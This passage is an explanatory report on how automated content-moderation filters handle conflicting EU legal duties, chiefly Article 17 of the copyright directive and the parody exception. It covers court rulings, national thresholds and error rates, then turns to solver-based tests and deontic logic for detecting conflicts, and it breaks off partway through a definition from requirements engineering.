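# AI compliance systems under legal duties that cannot all be met at once: finding the conflict, seeing which duty gives way, and writing specifications that show it

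## What compliance systems do and why their legal duties can collide

A compliance system is the software a company runs to meet a legal duty, together with the staff and procedures around it. On large online services the software is often a machine-learning classifier or a language model, because users upload far more than employees could check by hand. European law places many duties on these services, and some of them can conflict. A video site must block copies of protected songs and films but allow lawful quotation and parody. A messaging service faces demands to find child abuse material, but privacy law protects the confidentiality of the messages it would have to search. Duties are jointly unsatisfiable when no available system can fully meet all of them at once, though a system could meet each of them alone.

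Suppose a user uploads a three-minute video that mocks a pop singer and plays the singer's latest hit under the jokes for 40 seconds. The record company has not licensed the recording to the site, but has sent it a reference copy. Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive requires the site to make best efforts to keep that recording unavailable. Under the same article, the site's cooperation with record companies must not keep lawful uploads, including parodies, from the public. The first duty favours blocking the video, while the second favours leaving it up.

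A judge would find these rules consistent, because the video stays up if it is a lawful parody and comes down if it infringes copyright. But the site has to act within seconds, using software, before anyone has decided which it is.

### From upload to appeal

Large services typically pass each upload through a series of stages called a moderation pipeline. The simplest stage is matching. *Do You See What I See?* (Shenkman, Thakur and Llansó, 2021), a study for the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, explains how software reduces each file to a compact fingerprint, or hash, and compares it with the fingerprints of known files. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes shade, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash stays similar after small edits, so it can also find slightly altered copies. An upload filter compares uploads with reference files or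 patterns in this way and can block them before publication. A good filter will detect that the parody video contains 40 seconds of the recording.

That report is correct, but it does not settle whether the video is lawful. In *Deckmyn and Vrijheidsfonds* (2014), the Court of Justice of the EU held that a parody must evoke an existing work while being noticeably different from it, and must express humour or mockery. The case concerned a political calendar whose cover reworked a comic-book drawing of people scrambling for scattered coins, with people wearing veils and people of colour in their place. The Court told the Belgian judges that even if the drawing met both requirements, they still had to weigh all the circumstances and strike a fair balance, and that the rightholders had a legitimate interest in not having their work associated with a discriminatory message. So even a classifier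 that recognised mockery without error could not have decided the case.

Litigation over pastiche, a related exception to copyright, has lasted even longer. Two founders of the band Kraftwerk sued over a rhythm sample of about two seconds, looped in a song released in 1997. Matching software can search for such a sample in moments, but the courts have spent more than 20 years on whether its use was lawful. The Court of Justice of the EU's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for ‘pastiche’* (2026) still leaves the outcome to the German Federal Court of Justice. The test is whether someone familiar with the original would recognise an artistic or creative dialogue between the new work and the old one.

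Matching also cannot detect material that nobody has catalogued, so services train classifiers on many labelled examples to find it. A classifier gives each new item a score, which estimates how likely the item is to belong to a forbidden category. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system acts on items that score above it, for instance by blocking them. Shenkman and colleagues found that such models can do well on objective features, such as clear nudity or blood, and do poorly where the answer depends on context.

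Their finding is five years old, and services can now add a language model that takes the company's written policy and the upload's caption, transcript and images as input and returns a verdict with reasons. The model can take account of a joke, which a fingerprint cannot represent. It still has no access to facts outside its input, such as a licence the record company granted last week. If the policy contains contradictory instructions, the model will usually return a verdict anyway.

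Human moderators typically handle the middle of the range. A service can set two thresholds, so that the software blocks videos above the upper one, publishes those below the lower one, and sends the rest to a person. The service must then decide whether a video is visible while it awaits review. This decision matters because a topical joke can lose its point in a few days. Poland raised the problem of delay when it challenged Article 17 before the Court of Justice of the EU in *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022). The last stage is appeal. EU law requires all but the smallest platforms to offer one and forbids them to let software alone decide it.

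### The laws behind the duties

The copyright directive covers services that store large amounts of protected work uploaded by users, and that organise and promote it for profit. It excludes non-profit encyclopedias and platforms for sharing open-source software, among others. Article 17 treats the service as communicating the protected work that users upload to the public. The service therefore needs a licence or must show that it took certain steps, including blocking. Services less than three years old with a turnover below €10 million have lighter duties. Each member state writes the directive's rules into its own national law. The directive never mentions filters, but the Court accepted in *Poland* that many services cannot do without them. At the hearing, neither the EU institutions nor the governments supporting them could name an alternative.

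The Digital Services Act (DSA) is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. The adopted text (Council of the EU, 2022) covers intermediary services offered to people in the Union, wherever the company is based. These services include networks that carry data, caches, and hosts that store what users post. The DSA mostly regulates procedure and leaves other laws to define what is illegal. A host is not liable for illegal content as long as it has no actual knowledge of it, but once it has that knowledge, it must act expeditiously. Hosts must accept notices from anyone and explain their restrictions to the users affected. Platforms above small-business size must also accept complaints for at least six months after a decision and have qualified staff supervise the outcome.

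A stricter tier applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that the European Commission designates and supervises these services, while national authorities enforce the rules against smaller ones. The tier reached 28 services in August 2026, when the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT, the last as a search engine. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) gives January 2027 as their compliance deadline. Services in the tier must assess the systemic risks they create every year and reduce them. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to free expression and private life, so a measure that reduces one can increase another. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the EU Retail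 Platform's *The Digital Services Act* (2025). By the end of August 2026, fines totalled about €870 million, including €550 million owed by AliExpress, as Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*.

Article 8 of the DSA forbids imposing on services a general obligation to monitor what their users store or send, or to look for signs of illegal activity. The copyright directive repeats the ban for its own duties. A company may still scan voluntarily, and under Article 7 it does not lose its protection from liability merely because it does so diligently and in good faith. An upload filter is harder to reconcile with the ban, because software cannot find one song without checking every upload that might contain it. The Court of Justice of the EU addressed this by holding that the law cannot oblige a service to block content if the service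 would have to make its own independent assessment, in the light of the rightholder's information and the exceptions to copyright, to find that content unlawful. A plain copy of the whole song needs no such assessment, but the parody video probably does, and if so the law cannot require the site to block it at upload. To follow this rule, the filter must first be able to distinguish the parody from the copy.

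EU privacy law rests on two instruments. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs any handling of information about identifiable people. A company needs a legal basis for it, may collect no more than its purpose requires, and faces limits on letting software alone make decisions that significantly affect a person. The older ePrivacy Directive, from 2002, protects the confidentiality of communications. Nobody other than the users may listen to, store or intercept them without the users' consent, except where legislation permits it within narrow limits. The copyright directive and the DSA each contain a clause under which both privacy instruments continue to apply. These clauses give an engineer little help when the laws conflict, and Peers reports that, as of October 2026, courts ruling on the DSA had not yet discussed its overlap with other EU law. Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh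 (2026), in *Global AI Governance Overview*, reviewed more than 40 regulatory documents and concluded that a single AI decision can violate several regulations at once, with cumulative penalties.

### Results, efforts and two kinds of error

Duties differ in what counts as a breach. A company breaches an obligation of result if the stated outcome does not occur, however hard it tried. A haulier who promises to deliver a crate has this kind of obligation. A best-efforts obligation requires the steps that a diligent operator would take. A company can meet it even if the intended outcome does not occur, much as a surgeon can operate with proper skill and still lose the patient. For copyright blocking, the directive's preamble applies the diligent-operator standard and allows for the size of the service, the state of the art and the cost of the available tools.

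The two rules on the parody video differ in this respect. The duty to block requires only best efforts, while the duty to protect lawful uploads, as the Court of Justice of the EU read it, "prescribes a specific result to be achieved". A site therefore seems to be in breach if it blocks one parody, though it need not be if it misses one copy of the song. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *European Commission back tracks on user rights in Article 17 guidance* (2021) reports that lawyers on the users' side conclude from this that the duty of result overrides the duty of best efforts. Their argument is about how the law ranks the duties and is not evidence of what filters do. The directive also gives users a complaint procedure for wrongful blocks, which suggests that its drafters expected some.

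A filter can over-block, by blocking or removing lawful content, or under-block, by leaving up content that the law requires the service to block or remove. Suppose that a site receives ten million uploads a day, of which 10,000, or one in a thousand, are unlawful. At a low threshold, its classifier catches 95% of the unlawful uploads and wrongly flags 0.5% of the lawful ones. It then misses 500 unlawful uploads and blocks about 50,000 lawful ones, so roughly five in every six blocked uploads are lawful. If the operator raises the threshold so that false flags fall to 0.05% and detection falls to 80%, the site blocks about 5,000 lawful uploads and misses 2,000 unlawful ones. Moving the threshold reduces one error and increases the other, and a single threshold can eliminate both only if every unlawful upload scores higher than every lawful one.

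None of this shows up in overall accuracy. On the same figures, a system that blocked nothing would be 99.9% accurate, while the low-threshold classifier would be about 99.5% accurate and so look worse than no filter. Shenkman and colleagues make the same point about terrorist propaganda and recommend two other measures: recall, the share of forbidden items that the system catches, and precision, the share of flagged items that are forbidden.

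### Conflict, cost and vagueness

Companies have some interest in describing burdensome rules as impossible to follow, so "conflict" needs a strict definition. Many duties are merely expensive. If a site receives a million complaints a year and the law requires a human to deal with each one, the site can comply by hiring enough reviewers. Other duties are vague. The directive's "high industry standards of professional diligence" could mean several things, and one of those meanings may leave room for the competing duty. Courts look for such a meaning. In *Poland*, the judges relied on the principle that when a text allows more than one reading, they should prefer the one that keeps it consistent with fundamental rights.

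Legal duties truly conflict only when a company could not meet them all even with a generous budget and the most accommodating plausible reading of the law. Occasionally the texts themselves conflict, as when one order requires a company to delete a record and another requires it to keep the same record. More often the texts are compatible, but the company lacks the information to comply because no available system can sort cases as finely as the law does. The parody video may be a conflict of this second kind. A filter that separated parody from piracy reliably enough would remove the conflict, so any claim that duties cannot all be met depends on the technology available at the time and may later become false.

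This is only a candidate conflict because "best efforts" is a flexible standard. A site that blocked nothing would never block a parody, but it would fail to make best efforts against piracy. A system that blocks some material might satisfy both rules, depending on how much piracy a diligent operator may let through and how well the tools can tell it from parody.

The first question about any set of duties is whether an available system can meet them all at once. If none can, the next question is which duty gives way in practice. This may not be the duty that the law ranks lower, because somebody at the company has to pick a threshold and will have penalties and deadlines in mind. The last question is whether anyone would know. An undeclared trade-off is a duty that an operator meets less than fully without saying so in any document that a user, auditor or regulator can read. An operator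 can make such a trade-off without acting in bad faith. The maker of the parody may be told, correctly, that the video contains a protected recording, but learn nothing about the threshold that stopped it or how many other parodies were stopped that day.

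## Setting out the duties in testable form: the EU copyright filter rules

Before testing whether a site can obey all the copyright rules at once, an analyst has to rewrite them as separate requirements. Each requirement must state who owes what to whom, whether the standard is a result or best efforts, and what observable fact would prove a breach. Article 17 of the copyright directive is not written this way. Most of its ten paragraphs are long, and the duties that place opposing demands on a filter are in paragraphs 4, 7, 8 and 9.

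A video site owes these duties under the national laws that implement the directive, and the details differ between countries. The directive's wording is still the place to start, because every national law has to achieve the results the directive prescribes.

### What each paragraph requires

Under paragraph 4, a site is liable for every unlicensed work its users make available unless it can demonstrate that it took certain steps. It must have made best efforts to obtain a licence, and best efforts to keep specific works off the service once rightholders have sent the necessary information about them. When a rightholder sends a sufficiently substantiated notice, the site must take the work down expeditiously and then make best efforts to stop anyone from uploading it again. Only the takedown step lacks the words "best efforts", so a site that leaves a notified work online cannot defend itself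 by saying that it tried, although "expeditiously" gives it some latitude over timing.

An auditor can check whether the blocking duty has been triggered. The Court of Justice of the EU noted in paragraph 89 of *Poland* that a site is not liable for failing to block a work if the rightholder never supplied information about it. In the parody example, the record company triggered the duty by sending its reference copy. Paragraph 5 of Article 17 repeats the preamble's allowances for size and cost, and adds the type of service and its audience.

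Paragraph 7 protects users by providing that "cooperation" between sites and rightholders must not make lawful uploads unavailable. Cooperation is not a party anyone can sue, but the Court read the sentence as a duty on the sites. Henrik Saugmandsgaard Øe, the Advocate General in the case (an independent adviser who proposes a solution before the judges rule), went further. In his view, users can enforce this protection against both sites and rightholders, and a site may no longer agree by contract that a rightholder's bare allegation is enough to justify a block. Paragraph 7 also requires member states to let users rely on the exceptions for quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche.

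Paragraph 8 mainly bars lawmakers, regulators and courts from using Article 17 to impose general monitoring. It also requires a site to give rightholders, on request, adequate information about how its blocking practices work. Individual users, such as the maker of the blocked parody, have no matching right under Article 17. The site need only tell them, in its terms and conditions, that copyright exceptions exist. Users' organisations receive information about the practices, but only for a dialogue that the Commission organises.

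Paragraph 9 deals with mistakes. The site must run an effective and expeditious complaint procedure, process complaints without undue delay, and have a human review decisions to block or remove content. Rightholders must give reasons for requests to block or remove their works. Member states must provide out-of-court settlement and access to a court.

| Paragraph | Who owes what to whom | Standard | What would show a breach |
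|---|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | The site owes rightholders an attempt to obtain a licence | Best efforts | The site never approached a major rightholder it could easily identify |
| 4(b) | The site owes rightholders the blocking of works they have identified | Best efforts | An affordable tool in common use catches copies that this site misses |
| 4(c) | The site owes rightholders takedown after a proper notice | Result, with vague timing | The notified work is still online long afterwards |
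| 4(c) | The site owes rightholders the prevention of repeat uploads | Best efforts | The site never added the notified work to its filter |
| 7 | The site owes users the availability of lawful uploads | Result | The filter blocked an upload that was lawful |
| 7 | Member states owe users the listed exceptions | Result | National law omits one, such as pastiche |
| 8 | Public authorities owe sites and users freedom from general monitoring duties | Result | An authority orders blocking that the site could carry out only by judging legality itself |
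| 8 | The site owes rightholders information about its blocking practices | Result, with "adequate" left vague | The site refuses a request |
| 9 | The site owes users a complaint procedure with human review | Result, with vague timing | Software alone upheld a block after a complaint |

The last column shows that proving a breach of each main duty takes different evidence. A rightholder has to compare a site with the rest of the industry to show that the site made too little effort to block, while a user needs only one blocked upload to show a breach of paragraph 7. A court may still have to decide whether that upload was lawful.

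### How the Court fitted the duties together

Poland asked the Court of Justice of the EU to annul the duties to block identified works and prevent repeat uploads or, failing that, the whole of Article 17. The Court held the first request inadmissible because removing those duties alone would have left a different and much more lenient regime (paragraphs 20 and 21 of the judgment), but it admitted the second (paragraph 22). It therefore had to decide whether Article 17 as a whole was compatible with freedom of expression, and in doing so it explained how the article's requirements constrain one another.

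The judges largely agreed with Poland on the facts. They accepted that the duties in practice require sites to review uploads before publication (paragraph 53). They also found that many sites need filters to do this, since nobody at the hearing could name an alternative (paragraph 54). They held the legislature responsible for the resulting restriction on speech because it followed directly from the liability rules, rejecting the EU institutions' argument to the contrary (paragraph 56).

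The Court did not say what a compliant filter looks like. In paragraph 75 it relied on *UPC Telekabel*, its 2014 judgment about an internet access provider that had to block a website. That judgment accepted that a company may choose the measures best suited to its resources and compatible with its other obligations. Neither Article 17 nor the Court's judgment on it gives a match length or an error rate to test against, so the operator picks the threshold, and a court may judge the result later.

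*UPC Telekabel* also required measures to be strictly targeted so that they do not affect lawful users of a service, and the Court applied that limit to Article 17 in paragraph 81. In paragraph 78, it contrasts the best efforts that sites owe rightholders with the specific result they must achieve for lawful uploads. In paragraph 86, it rules out a filtering system that might not distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful content. The distinction is hard to draw because copyright exceptions vary between member states, some works are in the public domain only in some countries, and some authors post their own work free of charge. The ban on making sites block content that they would first have to assess independently is in paragraph 90.

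Taken literally, paragraphs 78 and 86 seem to forbid a filter from wrongly blocking any lawful upload. But paragraph 93 describes the complaint procedure as protection for cases where sites "nonetheless erroneously or unjustifiably block lawful content", which would be strange if a single error made the whole filter illegal. The Advocate General had written in point 214 of his opinion that a negligible number of wrongful blocks does not automatically breach paragraph 7 of Article 17, but that the error rate should be as low as possible, and that a site should not use an automatic tool for types of work where the rate would be significant. The judges cited other passages of his opinion with approval but not this one, so the tolerance for small errors rests on his authority and on an inference from paragraph 93.

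The parties also disagreed about when a site must take users' rights into account. France and Spain thought that a site could block everything containing an identified work and restore the lawful part after complaints. The Parliament, Council and Commission argued that the filter itself must let lawful uses through. The Advocate General agreed with the institutions because many users cannot tell whether their use is legal and so would not complain, and because topical posts would suffer from the delay that Poland had complained of. In *CJEU upholds Article 17*, Reda and Keller (2022) read the judgment as clearly rejecting the French and Spanish position. Paragraph 85 of the judgment supports their reading, since it excludes measures that "filter and block lawful content when uploading".

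### Manifest infringement and the earmarking exception

A filter needs a rule for deciding which matches to block. Article 17 required the Commission to issue guidance, which it published on 4 June 2021, three days before the deadline for national laws and ten months before the judgment. The guidance is not legally binding. Its main rule is that filters should in principle automatically block only "manifestly infringing" uploads. According to Cabrera Blázquez's summary, *European Commission: Guidance on Article 17* (2021), all other uploads should go online, and a human may review them afterwards if a rightholder objects.

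The Advocate General proposed much the same rule in more detail. He would let a site block copies that are identical to the protected work or equivalent to it, meaning changed so slightly that the public would not notice. Typical changes are reversing the picture or altering the playing speed. Under his rule, a site must presume that transformed works and short extracts in longer videos are lawful, as long as an exception is reasonably conceivable. He accepted that some infringing material would get through, because he thought the legislature considered blocking lawful content the more serious error. Rightholders could still send a reasoned notice afterwards.

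As an exception, the guidance lets rightholders "earmark" works whose unauthorised availability could cause them significant economic harm. Its examples are unreleased music and films and highlights of recent sports broadcasts. Sites must take particular care with uploads that contain earmarked works, even if the uploads are not manifestly infringing, and this may include a rapid human check before publication. A site that disregards an earmark is presumed to have failed its best-efforts duty until it proves otherwise.

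COMMUNIA's *A closer look at the final Commission guidance* gives the critics' case in detail. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain and users' rights, objects that the guidance sets no criteria for what a rightholder may earmark. The harm need only be possible, and a rightholder can claim that for almost any commercially valuable work. Since a site that ignores the earmark risks liability, and checking every match by hand is expensive, COMMUNIA expects sites to block every upload that contains an earmarked work. It also points out that the Commission had defended Article 17 before the Court by arguing that only manifest infringements would be blocked automatically. The Kluwer Copyright Blog adds that human review of uploads before publication is hard to reconcile with the ban on general monitoring. In an earlier defamation case, the Court allowed a filtering order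 because automated tools could carry it out without an independent assessment.

The guidance limits heightened care to cases where the risk of significant harm is high and the rightholder has properly justified the claim, and the extra human check is meant for time-sensitive material. A football league that earmarks a match for a weekend would fit within these limits. But the site has to judge the risk from what the rightholder tells it, and the site bears the penalty if it guesses wrong. The critics' claim that sites would block everything is a prediction, not an observation. Their objection to the rule's logic is stronger. A filter can read an earmark without error, but the earmark records what a work is worth to its owner, which has no bearing on whether a parody of it is lawful.

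The Advocate General wrote in a postscript to his opinion that he could not agree with earmarking if it meant blocking uploads just because a rightholder asserted a risk of harm, even when the uploads were not manifestly infringing. The judges did not mention earmarking. Reda and Keller conclude that it clearly fails the test in paragraph 85 of the judgment, and Wolters Kluwer's *Implementation Imperatives for Article 17 CDSM Directive* (2022) suggests more cautiously that the requirement of targeted filtering seems to rule it out.

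### The German limits

Germany wrote the same duties with numbers in them. Its Act on the Copyright Liability of Online Content-Sharing Service Providers creates a category of "presumably lawful" uses, which a site may not block automatically and must keep online until it has dealt with any complaint from the rightholder. To qualify, an upload must contain less than half of the other person's work, combine it with other content, and either count as a minor use or carry the uploader's flag that the law permits it. (A picture may appear whole.) Section 10 of the Act defines minor uses by size:

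- up to 15 seconds of a film or other moving images
- up to 15 seconds of an audio track
- up to 160 characters of a text
- up to 125 kilobytes of a photograph or graphic

The use must also be non-commercial or bring in only insignificant income.

Software can measure nearly all of this. Matching tools already report how many seconds of a recording an upload contains, and the site can add a button for uploaders to flag their videos. The parody video contains 40 seconds of the song, which is too long for a minor use. If the song lasts more than 80 seconds and the uploader flags the video as a parody, the site has to publish it. Under the Commission's guidance, the outcome depends on whether the record company has earmarked the song, and it has a strong incentive to earmark its latest hit.

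Germany also has a rule for works whose value lies in the first showing, but it is narrower than earmarking. According to the Kluwer Copyright Blog, section 7(2) of the Act suspends the safeguards for videos that are unpublished or still in their first broadcast. The safeguards return when the broadcast ends. Few people can parody a match before it ends, so the rule reflects both how likely an upload is to be lawful and how much damage it is likely to do. But Reda and Keller warn that the provision might not survive the Court's test.

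The numerical limits are proxies for lawful use, and they can be too lenient or too strict. A ten-second clip can infringe copyright, and a lawful quotation can run to several hundred characters. Reda and Keller call the 160-character text limit grossly insufficient, noting that the copyright directive's full name is longer. In 2022 they still considered the German law the only national version with a chance of meeting the Court's requirements, but said further research would have to establish whether it prevents over-blocking in practice. The German rule is useful to testers because they can check it line by line. An auditor can upload a 14-second extract with commentary over it and see whether the site blocks it, without asking a judge whether the commentary qualifies as criticism.

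The Advocate General thought some rule of this kind was necessary. He proposed thresholds for the share of matching content, combined with a way for users to flag an exception. He also insisted that these parameters be set through a transparent process under public supervision, not by sites and rightholders between themselves, because the parameters determine who can speak, even if they look like engineering details.

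### Two readings, tested against what a filter observes

Lawyers disagree about whether the duties in Article 17 conflict. In their 2021 article *Platform Liability Under Art. 17 of the Copyright in the Digital Single Market Directive*, Christophe Geiger and Bernd Justin Jütte argued that automated filters cannot properly separate legitimate from illegitimate uses. The article's subtitle calls automated filtering and fundamental rights "an impossible match". A Wolters Kluwer post on the position after the judgment similarly notes that the Court accepts only filters that can tell lawful from unlawful content without a separate legal assessment, yet infringement depends on context. The post concludes that the real balance has to come from complaint and dispute procedures, which should therefore be stronger than those in the Digital Services Act.

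Paul Keller and Felix Reda defend the opposite reading. They treat the protection of lawful uploads as the higher duty because paragraph 7 requires a result. On their reading, a site that lets a doubtful upload through has not breached paragraph 4, because that paragraph never required efforts that would block lawful content. The Commission argued the same before the Court, and the Advocate General agreed that paragraph 7 is more binding than paragraph 4. The judgment confirms in paragraph 78 that the two duties differ in kind but does not explicitly rank them, so the claim that paragraph 7 outranks paragraph 4 is a well-supported inference.

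These readings can be tested on two uploads. The parody has 40 seconds of the song under its jokes. Suppose another user posts 40 seconds of the same song under holiday photographs, with no licence and no applicable exception. A matching tool can measure the extract's length, its share of the song and any change in speed, but all of these are the same for both videos. As the Advocate General put it, such tools "detect content and not copyright infringements". Any rule based on the match alone must therefore block both videos or publish both.

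If the site had to achieve both results, it could not comply, and the pessimists would be right. Under Keller's reading, the site publishes both uploads. The parody stays up, the holiday video infringes copyright for a while, and the rightholder can send a notice. Ranking the duties therefore settles the conflict for ambiguous uploads like these.

A different pair of uploads is harder for Keller. One user uploads a complete, unaltered copy of the song without permission. A second user uploads the same file with a licence that the record company granted but never reported to the site. The filter again cannot tell the uploads apart. Publishing both would mean publishing every complete copy, which would leave little of the duty to block. Blocking both stops a lawful upload, which paragraph 7 forbids. The Advocate General accepted this result, writing that a site may presume an identical copy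 to be illegal and leave the uploader to prove a licence, or show that the work is in the public domain, through the complaint procedure. Reda and Keller hold that automatic blocking is permissible only where it cannot block licensed or public-domain works, and they would make rightholders supply better information to achieve this. A register of licences would let the filter tell these two uploads apart, but no such register is likely to be complete, and some rightholders claim works they do not own.

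Ranking the duties reduces the conflict but does not remove it. It settles the dispute over parody and quotation, provided that the site really does publish in doubtful cases. A smaller group of wrongful blocks remains among plain copies, and whether these break the law depends on how much error an obligation of result allows. If it allows none, Geiger and Jütte's phrase is accurate for any filter that blocks anything on a large site. If it allows a negligible number, as the Advocate General thought, a careful operator may be able to comply, depending on error rates that someone has to estimate.

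The Advocate General wrote in 2021 that recognition tools were "currently" unable to assess context. A language model might well separate the jokes from the holiday photographs, which would make it easier for a filter to satisfy paragraph 86 of the judgment. The filter would still have no information about the unreported licence. It is also unclear whether better tools would enlarge the duty to block. Paragraph 90 limits what the law can require of a site, and the Court has not said whether using a model to identify parody counts as the independent assessment that sites cannot be required to make.

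### National laws and the 2026 review

Most member states have left these questions to the sites. Nobre (2026), in *The Post-DSM Copyright Report*, published by COMMUNIA, compared how all 27 wrote the protection of lawful uploads into national law. Nineteen only restated the abstract duty. Five (Austria, Bulgaria, Czechia, Germany and Sweden) added specific safeguards that apply before a site blocks anything, such as numerical thresholds, user flags, or standards based on how likely an infringement is. Italy, Lithuania and Spain did neither. The comparison is desk research that relied partly on machine translation, and national experts did not systematically check it, so individual classifications may be wrong. A few errors would not change the pattern, because the group of nineteen is so large.

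Some national laws also seem to directly contradict the judgment. Reda and Keller reported in 2022 that the Spanish and Italian rules kept a disputed upload offline until the dispute was over. Lawful uses also vary by country. Nobre found that Czechia, Latvia and Spain still did not cover caricature, parody and pastiche in full, while five other countries protected them only on the platforms that Article 17 covers. An operator that runs one filter across the Union therefore works under several definitions of a wrongful block. In the countries that only restated the duty, an auditor who wants a testable requirement has to set the threshold or use Germany's.

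The European Commission could supply a common threshold, and its review of the whole directive gives it an occasion to do so. A Commission staff document on smaller services had put off any overall assessment of Article 17 to that review, no earlier than 7 June 2026. In May a Commission official, Sabina Tsakova, told a public meeting that the evaluation had formally begun. According to COMMUNIA (2026), which hosted the meeting, she said that it would look at how the rules work in practice, not at whether member states had complied, and that an outside contractor was preparing case studies that include Article 17.

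The European Commission opened a public call for evidence on 18 May, announced in *Commission seeks views for the review of EU copyright rules* (2026). It covered both the effects of the 2019 directive and possible new legislation, and stayed open until 25 June. According to the Authors' Rights Initiative's *Report on the review of the 2019 EU rules on copyright* (2026), 432 organisations replied. Szczepanski (2026), in *Copyright: Brussels Avoids a Controversial Reopening of the 2019 Directive*, interpreted the double purpose as a way to legislate on newer problems without reopening the directive, which had caused a fierce fight.

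The Commission's next step, a further consultation that ran from 29 September to 3 November, fits that interpretation. The notice, the European Commission's *La Commission sollicite un retour d’information sur les défis*, lists generative AI, piracy of live events and similar content, payments to performers and music producers, and scientific research. The questionnaire, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright environment*, has no section on Article 17. But it has one on the piracy of time-sensitive content, the kind of material for which the Commission devised earmarking, so the old argument may return there. Governments are pressing on a different issue, AI. Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026) reported on 17 November that 11 of them wanted new rules for it. As of early December 2026, the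 Commission appears not to have published its evaluation of Article 17 or proposed any change to it.

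## Testing whether the duties can be met together

Once the duties are written as separate requirements, an analyst can use four tests to check whether any system could meet them all. The order of the tests matters because a set of duties can pass one and fail the next. The analyst looks first for outright contradictions, then for contradictions that arise only in certain situations, then for facts the system would need but does not have, and finally for error rates that no available classifier can achieve together.

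### Writing the duties as formulas

A satisfiability solver is a program that takes a set of logical statements and searches for a way to make them all true at once. If there is one, the set is satisfiable and the solver returns an example. If there is none, many solvers can return an unsatisfiable core, which is a subset of the statements that cannot all be true together. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers also handle numbers, so they can represent the deadlines and extract lengths in legal rules.

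The parody video with 40 seconds of a hit song makes a small test case. Take three duties and two facts:

- If an upload matches a reference file, the site blocks it.
- If an upload is lawful, the site does not block it.
- If a user complains, a human reviews the decision.
- This video matches a reference file.
- This video is lawful.

The solver finds that the three duties alone can all be met, for example if every matching upload infringes copyright. When the analyst adds the two facts, no solution remains. The core consists of the blocking duty, the protection of lawful uploads and both facts. It does not include the complaint duty, so rewriting the complaint procedure would not remove the contradiction.

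A core is minimal if removing any one of its members leaves statements that can all be true. Solvers do not always return a minimal core, but an analyst can get one by deleting statements one at a time and rerunning the solver after each deletion. A long list of duties may contain several cores, so repairing one contradiction does not prove that the rest of the list is consistent.

The result also depends on the translation. The copyright directive requires only best efforts at blocking, so the first statement above is stricter than the law. If the analyst changes it to "if an upload matches a reference file and is not lawful, the site blocks it", the contradiction disappears, and the result matches that of the judge who would find the two rules consistent. So the analyst has to try every plausible translation before reporting a conflict.

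Language models can now do much of the translating. *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (Hsia, Yu and Jiang, 2026) used one to turn financial statutes and 87 enforcement cases from Taiwan's financial regulator into solver statements, and 86.2% of the generated code was correct. In one case, an insurer's capital ratio was about 111%, low enough that the law required a recovery plan and further measures. The insurer had submitted the plan but not carried it out. When the researchers added the statement that no penalty applied, the solver reported a contradiction. The core contained the statements on the insurer's capital classification, the penalty conditions and the required measures.

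Their method can hide real conflicts between duties. Before it adds the facts of a case, it checks whether the encoded statutes are consistent with each other. If they are not, it treats the contradiction as a translation error and reworks the statements until the contradiction disappears, even when the duties really do conflict. This procedure makes sense when the law is coherent and the translator often makes mistakes.

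A person should therefore compare each core with the legal text before anyone changes the encoding. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) makes this easier by tracing each core back to the provisions involved. A core may also show that the dispute is over the facts rather than the duties. In *Which Changes Matter?* (2026), language models argue for the prosecution and the defence, and the core identifies where their versions of the facts conflict.

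A core does not show which duty should give way. *Delta1 with LLM* (2026) includes a small policy example in which full transparency and strict privacy contradict each other, and its method labels transparency the inconsistent policy. But if the core is minimal, dropping the privacy rule would restore consistency just as well. The analyst has to choose between them using a ranking of the duties, and must either find that ranking in the law or state it openly.

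### Why standard deontic logic cannot represent a conflict

Philosophers have developed a logic for duties, called deontic logic. Its standard version adds an operator, O, to ordinary logic, so that O(block) means "it is obligatory that the site blocks the video". One of its axioms is that if something is obligatory, its opposite is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* calls this axiom "No Conflicts" and illustrates the problem with someone who promises one person that a thing will happen and another person that it will not. People do make such promises and seem to incur both obligations, but in the standard logic a description of their situation is a contradiction.

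The axiom follows from how the logic defines obligation. Something is obligatory if it is true in every acceptable world, meaning every possible world in which people fulfil all their obligations. The logic assumes that at least one such world always exists. When duties cannot all be met, no such world exists, so the logic rules out the situation that the analyst is trying to detect.

Deleting the axiom still leaves a problem known as deontic explosion, which *Tolerating Deontic Conflicts by Adaptively Restricting Inheritance* (Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus, 2012) describes. Suppose the site must block the video and must not block it. The logic combines two obligations into one, so the site must both block and not block the video. In ordinary logic, any statement follows from a contradiction. Since this logic also makes obligatory whatever follows from an obligation, the site must both delete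 every account and keep every account.

To stop the explosion, logicians have to give up one of these steps. Some change the ordinary logic so that a contradiction no longer implies everything, and others restrict the combining of obligations. Lou Goble's systems restrict inheritance, so that an obligation passes to its consequences only if the act is also permitted, meaning that no opposite obligation exists. The user has to add these permissions by hand, which is risky when a conflict is hidden in a long list of rules. Strasser and colleagues automate the adding of permissions by treating obligations as free of conflict unless the premises show otherwise. Where there are no conflicts, their logic gives the same results as the standard one.

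An analyst can run a first test without the obligation operator. The statements in the parody example describe what the site does, not what it ought to do, so an unsatisfiable result means that no conduct fulfils every duty. It does not show whether all the duties exist. A legislature can easily enact two duties that a company cannot fulfil together, but in standard deontic logic the existence of both is a contradiction, which would suggest that someone has misread the law.

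### Duties that clash only in some situations

The three duties in the parody example were consistent until someone supplied a lawful video that matched a reference file. An analyst who had not thought of such a video would have missed the conflict. Requirements engineers, who specify what software must do before anyone builds it, have a method for finding these situations. *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering* (van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier, 1998) studies a weak form of conflict called divergence. Divergent goals are compatible in general but contradict each other under some boundary condition, which is a situation that can actually occur.

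The definition, which van Lamsweerde restated in *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* in 2001, has three parts. Let G₁ to Gₙ be the goals, D the known facts about the environment, and B the candidate boundary condition.

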